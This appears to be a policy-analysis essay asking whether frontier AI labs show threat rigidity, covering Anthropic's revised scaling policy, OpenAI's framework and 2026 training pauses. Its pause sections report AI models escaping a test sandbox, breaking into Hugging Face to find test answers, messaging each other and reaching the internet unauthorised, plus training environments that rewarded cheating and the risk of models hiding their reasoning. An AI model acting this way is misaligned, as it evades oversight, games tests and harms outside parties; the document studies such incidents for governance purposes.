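Most of the published evidence on this comes from Anthropic's accounts of failings in its own tests. In the update log for its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) lists several from the framework's first year. Some tests omitted basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions can make a model look less dangerous than it is, though Anthropic thought a large effect was unlikely.

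The framework had also required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that this made its teams test often instead of improving the tests, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. The old rule had encouraged repetition, so relaxing it may have made testing less routine, though it would have looked like a cut to an outsider who counted rounds of testing.

By early 2026, some tests could no longer show whether a model had reached a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. A rigid lab would have kept relying on the old tests. Anthropic admitted the problem and published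 an extra report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But it still released the model, and its evidence included the staff survey that METR later criticised.

Anthropic has also changed how it tests. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and declared the project complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The system improves on an old test, because it looks for the same kind of failure in the filters that guard against biological weapons.

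### More money for the same cycle

The newspapers Gilbert studied paid for a new product but managed it with their old routines. Frontier labs spend far more, and much of their money goes to the routines they already have. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, will mostly buy what its release cycle already needs. Anthropic therefore doesn't show resource rigidity in the sense of refusing to spend, but its spending is poor evidence that it has changed how it works. In 2026, OpenAI's Mark Chen described shorter release cycles, which also follow the same routine, only faster.

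But keeping to the cycle is weak evidence that a lab is responding to threat. Labs followed it before they came under so much pressure, and it has made them rich. A lab with no rivals might well do the same, as might one that calculated its chances carefully. The evidence would be stronger if a lab continued the cycle despite having good reason to think it had stopped working. Safety frameworks help identify such cases because they state in advance when a lab should interrupt the cycle.

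### What Anthropic promised before 2026

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The policy listed capability thresholds and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold.

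The policy was most specific about a level of safeguards called ASL-3. If Anthropic needed these safeguards but could not implement them immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If that was also impossible, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the company met the ASL-3 security standard.

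A footnote in Anthropic's RSP said the company might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, explains that the original 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

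The commitment was therefore always conditional, but Anthropic had encouraged people to take it seriously. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an early account of the policy, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to maintain a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

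The stricter standards became recommendations for the industry. One is that developers of AI that can dramatically speed up research should make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic no longer promises to meet this standard on its own, or to pause until it does.

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

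- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of safety.
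- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promise about being ahead is close to what happens in Armstrong's race model when everyone's capability is public, where the stronger team takes as many precautions as its lead allows. But both promises to delay require evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information. If every lab adopted the same terms, each would be waiting for evidence about the others' models, which the others have commercial reasons to hide.

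### Two explanations from one company

Anthropic's official reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the commitment before it had reason to use the escape clause.

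Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says, however, that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. He gives this account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He also doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

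According to Karnofsky, the old policy worked when its goals were within reach. Many departments had to cooperate to defend models against jailbreaks, and they did so because the company's leaders backed a public goal. The next level of safeguards included protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the thresholds for these safeguards within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights by then without a pause, possibly of years, or something close to one. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

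If he is right, a strict safety rule can produce restriction of information. In the Leiden experiments, people clung to a wrong answer when the disagreement itself was the threat. A test result that could halt a company's main business is a much greater threat, and the people who interpret it have reason to hope for a particular answer. They could be more honest if the result no longer threatened to halt the business.

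Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research fits this argument but doesn't prove it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company had earlier told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, says that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card and the announcement are compatible, since the announcement was not based on any current model.

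Under the 2025 policy, such a dramatic acceleration would have required, at a minimum, security against state-level attackers. Anthropic may have found the announcement easier to make because it no longer triggered that requirement. A supporter of the old rule would reply that a warning is of little use if it doesn't require any action.

Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have moved others to act. They say a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own rules and skip the new reports.

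Karnofsky doubts that a pause would send a useful signal. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped work under such uncertainty would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

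Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, and they point out that the company sets those goals and judges its own progress.

### Four revisions by July

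Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on 2 December. The last column of the table is a judgment.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clarified the AI research threshold and added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover | Firmer wording, but no new duty |
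| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and changed when Anthropic must analyse a single model | Unclear |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrowed the AI research threshold, reduced the number of staff guaranteed an unredacted risk report, and required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

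Since the July change to the AI research threshold, AI can double the speed of research without meeting it. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace. The threshold is not met, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. Narrowing a threshold when close to meeting it invites suspicion, but Anthropic announced four months after the change that it had met the narrower version.

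The change in who sees the reports looks like restriction of information. Version 3.0 promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while version 3.4 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited sensitive information and the company's growth as reasons. Even so, staff are entitled to more than they were in 2025, when most could expect only summaries. The trust's new powers are also evidence against constriction of control, because they give people outside management more say in who checks the company's work.

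### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

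This is somewhat stricter than the escape clause Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI could use its clause only after a rival had released a system, whereas Anthropic could use its own if a rival was merely about to pass a threshold. But a lab in a hurry would judge for itself whether it had met OpenAI's conditions, and it would be most tempted to decide that it had when a rival had just released a system.

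OpenAI said in 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which could mean tightening the exception, widening it or replacing it with something like Anthropic's appendix. The most useful things to check are whether the new version keeps the conditions and, if it drops any, whether OpenAI cites a rival's behaviour as a reason.

### Can a lab be rigid by changing its rules?

Abandoning a safety rule can be consistent with threat rigidity, because the hypothesis is that an organization under threat falls back on the response it has practised most. Anthropic had released many models but had little or no practice at pausing to comply with its policy. A lab that drops an untried rule to protect its release cycle could therefore be rigidly following its usual routine. On the night before Challenger's launch, the participants similarly kept the format of their usual review but stopped requiring proof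 of safety.

The timing gives this interpretation some support. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that its model had reached it. The promises Anthropic kept unconditional also fit, since it can publish reports, set goals and maintain existing protections without moving a release date. Karnofsky says openly that he prefers measures that reduce a lot of risk with little commercial harm. However, he had been arguing for the change for about a year, so it is unlikely to have been a sudden response to one difficult test. Dated internal drafts would show how far the plan had got before Opus 4.6.

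A racing lab would have made the same change for a different reason, and should reverse the change if its rivals accept the same limits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 share filing as saying that the company would host outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The appendix makes the racing explanation partly testable. If every rival could show that it had contained the risk and Anthropic still refused to wait, the race would no longer explain Anthropic's behaviour, and rigidity about shipping would become a much more plausible explanation.

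If Anthropic was learning from a flawed rule, the new arrangements should work better in the ways Karnofsky predicted. So far the record is fairly good. By 2 April, Anthropic had completed two Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch research projects. Completing the jailbreak system early is better evidence, because the company had said it was only moderately confident of success. In August it also raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment. A harder test will come when an important goal slips just before a major release. A lab that had learned from the old rule would at least consider delaying the release, while one that was rigid about shipping would change the goal.

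Anthropic's decision-making looks more like calculation and learning than threat rigidity. Karnofsky discusses several alternatives, including keeping the old policy until the company had to invoke the escape clause, and gives reasons for rejecting each. A group that had stopped considering unfamiliar options would be unlikely to produce such a list. But Karnofsky was the main advocate of the change and wrote this account on the day Anthropic announced it, so it is weaker evidence than a record of the arguments made before Anthropic decided.

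## Why did some labs slow down under pressure in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training anyway, while competing with each other to build better models and go public. Threat rigidity predicts that a lab under so much pressure will keep to its release cycle, so these slowdowns are the main evidence against applying the hypothesis to AI developers.

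### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see how much they could do. The models got out of a supposedly isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. OpenAI's staff didn't notice until 19 July, about a week after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it.

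OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May, when models were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. OpenAI also had monitors that could have caught the behaviour, but it had not used them on this test. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model.

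Monitoring is expensive, so leaving it off could have been a deliberate choice to save money. Telling colleagues about something strange takes little effort, so the failure to do so looks more like restriction of information. But OpenAI's account doesn't connect this lapse to competition, and large companies also fail to pass on warnings when they aren't under pressure.

A second problem concerned Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

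On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

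The slowdown was modest. OpenAI held the large run for at most forty days after the discovery on 19 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. But she notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, so the company was not falling back on a familiar routine.

The slowdown also has ongoing costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

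If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied before Challenger's launch. It also lets the staff on call stop a run, whereas threat rigidity predicts that such decisions will move to more senior people. How well the rule works will depend on whether a researcher feels able to halt an expensive run at night.

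### Anthropic says no pause is needed

In its first slowdown of the year, Anthropic limited a release. On 7 April it revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). In June it released a newer model in two configurations (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 ran without them for chosen partners.

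Holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it used "heavily" for coding and other internal work and had no plans to sell. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if it kept going while others slowed. A lab that withholds its best model can still use it to build the next one, and rivals learn less about what is possible.

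The August report also included Anthropic's view that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had described. Axios presented this as a split with OpenAI, which announced its own pause four days later. But the two companies had behaved more alike than their statements suggest. After its models' break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on, for several weeks. It disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when most of the training had already resumed.

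Anthropic had made a bigger pause in the spring, before any of these incidents became public. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. Separately, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

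The April freeze is harder to reconcile with threat rigidity than anything OpenAI did, because Anthropic looked for problems before an accident forced it to. However, it had a commercial reason to look, since a model that learns to cheat on tasks is a worse product. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the automated monitors' alerts as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

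### A letter and an essay about pacing

On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that soon had 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

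Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count made that evening. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought it understated the danger and complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security problems to the replacement of humanity.

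Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

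His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check a lab's work but doesn't slow the lab down. The other two would limit speed, but they depend on rivals and governments, and antitrust law restricts what companies can agree to.

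Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A lab calculating its chances in a race could have taken the same position throughout, because it would gain from slowing its rivals and lose from slowing alone.

### Did a rule force OpenAI to stop?

OpenAI had promised in advance to hold back a model as dangerous as Astra. It first published its safety framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the framework's Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

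The dates fit this explanation for Astra but not for the first pause in training. By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That was more than a week before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Pachocki also said that some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required, according to 杨.

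The rule does seem to have worked in August. Karnofsky thought strict rules put pressure on staff, but OpenAI's staff still concluded that they could not rule out the dangerous ability, and the company announced this the next day. The rule may have survived because OpenAI needed only a few weeks to build safeguards it considered good enough, whereas Anthropic had faced a possible pause of years.

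A rule that a company can rewrite is still a weak constraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to change a threshold or work around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. By 18 August, OpenAI had decided to revise its framework while still applying it to Astra. But it kept the Critical label and accepted a delay.

### The accident, the staff and Washington

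OpenAI's own accident is the best explanation for the two-week pause. The company later wrote that the pause came after the break-in and gave it time to strengthen its training systems. But it told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Altman said no single event had been decisive. Both statements could be true of the whole programme of changes, which also dealt with Astra. Calling the pause "pacing" also sounds better than calling it an emergency repair, so Altman's earlier remark about what the break-in forced OpenAI to do is probably better evidence of how the pause began.

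Staff pressure is harder to separate from what the leaders wanted. Andrew Freedman's claim that more researchers would have left without a pause is plausible, but he is an outsider. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed the letter, and Altman said the company had helped shape its wording, so it isn't evidence of a staff revolt. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, because staff at rival labs had just agreed publicly that slowing down could become necessary.

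Politicians disagreed about whether AI labs should slow down. An article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. About a week before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of the big AI companies demanding a pause, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. By then OpenAI had been holding back training for some time, so Sanders's letter can't have started the pause. In September, President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about Astra, which suggests that the administration hadn't ordered the delay.

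Political pressure better explains how much OpenAI disclosed. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, former board member Helen Toner said the company "should share far more details", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. OpenAI published a full technical report about a month later.

### Was slowing down good business?

A lab that cares only about profit could still have paused. Another break-in might have brought lawsuits, lost customers and hostile laws, and a few weeks of delay would have cost much less than that. Owners of nuclear reactors have a similar reason to pay for repairs that prevent a shutdown. The delay also didn't obviously hurt OpenAI's position, since Mowshowitz cited Astra's strength as one explanation for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

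Sceptics suspect self-interest. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, lists several ways the leading labs could gain from a slowdown. They could head off stricter laws, such as Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The labs could also use the time to earn back what they had spent, and they could blame a pause if their models stopped improving.

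The last suggestion fits the evidence badly. Astra was much better at hacking than OpenAI's previous model, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it applies to Amodei's proposals for the industry, not to the pauses. When OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, it did not hinder a Chinese rival and gave that rival two weeks to catch up.

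*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set the rules for everyone. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he would be right to worry even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that outside evaluation will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle their commitments and publish them.

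OpenAI also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. This could be a substantial sacrifice, given how much Anthropic raised, though investors' doubts about OpenAI might have delayed the offering anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The April freeze partly supports that claim, though outsiders can't tell how much revenue it cost the company.

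TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* raises a different doubt, that such a pause may not last under commercial pressure. OpenAI's pause did end quickly. On 26 August the company was still holding its largest run to gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, and two days later it restarted the run. It may have obtained that evidence by then, because in its tests Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of attempts. But OpenAI was testing its own model and had strong commercial reasons to want a good result.

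### Prediction or hindsight?

The 1981 article predicts that a group will open up if it blames itself for a threat or expects to lose. At first sight, OpenAI's response fits this prediction. The company wrote that the break-in "should never have occurred", admitted that it had failed to escalate early warnings, invited METR to investigate and began to monitor far more of its work.

But the same prediction includes falling unity, unstable leadership and looser control. OpenAI did lose several safety leaders in 2026, but Altman showed no sign of losing his authority, and executives and junior researchers signed the same letter. Control loosened in that staff on call gained the power to stop a run, but it tightened in that the company restricted access to networks and to its models' weights. The 1981 article also doesn't predict that a group that blames itself will slow down. Such a group might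 hear every objection and continue without slowing down.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI emphasized its models' unusual capabilities and mentioned an unknown flaw in another company's software. It called for better safeguards but did not mention the warning from May. OpenAI admitted fault more fully on 26 August, after the two-week pause had ended. Its leaders may have blamed themselves privately from the first day, but the public statements can't establish that they did so before deciding to stop. If OpenAI had said nothing more and carried on training, a supporter of the theory could have quoted the first statement as proof that the company blamed an outside cause.

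Anthropic could blame its July incidents partly on an outside partner, and it paused less than OpenAI did that summer. The theory would predict this for a lab that blamed itself less, but Anthropic's models had done less damage, which is reason enough for a smaller pause. Its longest freeze was also in April, when it had no public accident to blame on anyone.

The two companies' pauses followed accidents, faults in training and dangerous abilities in their own models. Neither company is known to have slowed down because a rival had pulled ahead. A lab can reduce the first kind of threat by stopping, but when a competitor releases a better model, stopping makes the threat worse.

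## Which observable signs would show threat rigidity at an AI developer?

Testing for threat rigidity at a lab means comparing its behavior soon after a rival overtakes it with its behavior at quieter times. The ten signs below are proposed applications of the 1981 hypothesis to labs, and nobody has validated them as a set. Any outsider can get the data marked "public", while "inside" data would have to come from the lab or an evaluator working there.

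| Sign | Definition | Data source | Baseline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's gain | A rival's release in the past 30 days beats the lab's best model on widely used tests | Public: release dates and scores | The lab's releases with no such event | Both labs were waiting for the same new chips |
| Power to stop a release | Number of people or bodies who can each block it | Public on paper, inside in practice | The last comparable release | The lab merged two overlapping committees |
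| Timing of safety advice | Whether safety advisers gave their opinion before leaders fixed the release date | Inside: approval records | Releases before the threat | The date was provisional |
| Testing window | Days evaluators have with a near-final model before release | Partly public: system cards and evaluators' reports | Comparable earlier models | Automated tests take less time |
| Outside access | What external evaluators can see, and what they can publish without permission | Partly public: evaluators' reports | The previous agreement | A leak led the lab to tighten security |
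| Recorded dissent | Written safety objections per release, and the share that reach whoever decides | Inside: approval records | Quieter periods | The model had fewer faults |
| Unanswered warnings | Days between a safety report's arrival and a decision-maker's reply | Inside: message logs | Similar reports before the threat | The report repeated a known finding |
| New tests | Share of the evaluations in a system card that the previous card lacks | Public: system cards | The lab's earlier cards | The old tests still work |
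| Framework changes | Number of stricter and looser changes in each revision | Public: published versions | Revisions at quieter times | The lab repaired a badly designed rule |
| Computing for safety | Share of all computing that goes to safety tests, monitoring and research | Inside: usage records | Earlier quarters | One huge training run inflated the total |

### Deciding when a lab is under threat

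The ideal measure of threat would be how alarmed the developer's leaders are, but outsiders seldom see this, and leaders may declare a code red only to focus staff. A rival's release is a crude substitute, but its date is public.

The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and in a crowded market almost all of a lab's releases can fall within it. Suppose a lab has four rivals that each release a notable model every 60 days on average, at random times. About 86% of 30-day periods would then include at least one rival's release, leaving few of the lab's own releases for the baseline. The table therefore counts only rival releases that beat the lab's best model.

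A lab may also have set its testing schedule before the rival's release, in which case the release can't explain the schedule. Or the lab may hear that a rival is about to launch and hurry to launch first. That launch would count as part of the baseline and hide some of the effect. Researchers should find out when the lab set its schedule, if they can, and look separately at launches that came just before a rival's.

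### A baseline from the AI Safety Index

A rough baseline already exists for some of the signs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

The reviewers found it hard to tell who can stop a release. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework doesn't specify any power for its board over these decisions, and xAI's doesn't define who makes them. A researcher could record these arrangements now and check whether they change after a rival gains ground. But a written veto is weak evidence of real control, so the researcher would also need to know how often anyone has used it.

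The index also shows a problem with measuring the testing window. OpenAI disclosed that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Suppose a lab's staff start using a model widely on 1 March, evaluators test it from 20 March to 10 April, and the lab releases it on 1 May. The evaluators had three weeks with the model before the public release, but staff were already using it widely when testing began. Researchers should record the dates of both broad internal use and public release, and measure the window back from the first if the model could do harm inside the company.

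The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges in their safety frameworks to pause on their own. Yet Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-. Threat rigidity is a claim about change, so the relevant evidence is whether a lab has loosened its rules, even if they remain the strongest in the industry. If four labs loosen similar rules within a couple of years, the cause may also be something they share rather than a particular rival's success.

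The overall grades are less useful for this purpose. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in the summer 2026 edition, but between the two, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator. Because companies control most of the evidence, a low grade may mean that a lab is secretive, careless or both.

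### Counting tests, rules and computing power

Counting new tests takes some judgment. If a system card describes 40 evaluations and 10 of them were not in the previous card, the share of new tests is 25%. But some of those 10 may be harder versions of old tests, and only a test of something the model could not do before, such as running unattended for days, shows that the lab has moved away from its routine. Two people should classify the tests separately, without knowing which cards followed a rival's gain.

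Adding up changes to a safety framework can hide the important ones. When Anthropic revised its framework in July 2026, it narrowed the threshold for AI research and promised to disclose redactions. Counting the first change as looser and the second as stricter gives a total of zero, even though only the first could affect when a model is released. A separate count of changes that could delay a release would be more informative.

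Safety's share of a lab's computing can fall while the amount rises. If a lab doubles its safety computing from 5 units to 10 while its total grows from 100 to 400, the share drops from 5% to 2.5%. The drop would indicate resource rigidity only if the new models needed more safety work than those 10 units could support. A rising share is also ambiguous, because the extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 would raise it even if every test stayed the same. The newspapers Gilbert studied spent generously and kept their old habits, so this sign needs to be read together with the share of tests that are new.

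### Asking the staff

Surveys can reveal signs that no public document records. Slyngstad and co-authors have developed a survey scale for threat rigidity, which a lab could give to its staff at regular intervals. Yang, Secchi and Homberg developed one for defensive routines in public organizations, so someone would have to check that it works in a fast-growing technology company. Defensive routines are what people do at work to avoid embarrassment and threat, and they keep an organization from finding hidden problems.

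People who score high on such a scale may not behave as the hypothesis predicts. In *From Threat Rigidity to Sabotage* (2026), Martins, da Silva Junior and colleagues surveyed 229 IT professionals in eight countries about changes to their digital workplaces. Threat rigidity was associated with more negative emotions and more sabotage but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, not with less team learning. If that holds at AI labs, a survey could find plenty of rigidity among staff who are still learning from one another, so researchers would also need to measure the flow of information directly.

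Dangerous industries have long experience with this kind of measurement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy on safety culture lists nine traits of a healthy organization, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. But asking lab staff whether they feel free to speak might miss threat rigidity, because when a group has united against an outside threat, morale can be high and few people may feel silenced. It would be better to ask about events: "In the past month, did you have a safety concern that you did not report?" Staff should get the same questions on fixed dates, because managers who can choose the date may avoid a bad week.

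The American Petroleum Institute's standard for refineries and chemical plants relies less on opinions and sorts indicators into four tiers. The top two count leaks by severity. The third counts challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth tracks everyday discipline, such as overdue inspections. Events in the lower tiers are far more frequent and can be counted before anyone gets hurt. At a lab, the third tier could include alerts that made staff stop a model, and the fourth could include overdue tests and unanswered safety reports.

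Unanswered reports are probably the most useful sign in the table, because they help distinguish rigidity from a calculated race. They are also among the hardest for an outsider to see.

### What the law makes labs report

Laws now require some developers to publish part of this data. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, these companies must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

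The law does not require a company to state how many days the testing took or to name who can veto a release, though the company's framework must describe its internal governance.

The law is more helpful on changes to safety frameworks, because a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A justification that mentions competitors is direct evidence of why the company made the change. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare what a company knew with what it published.

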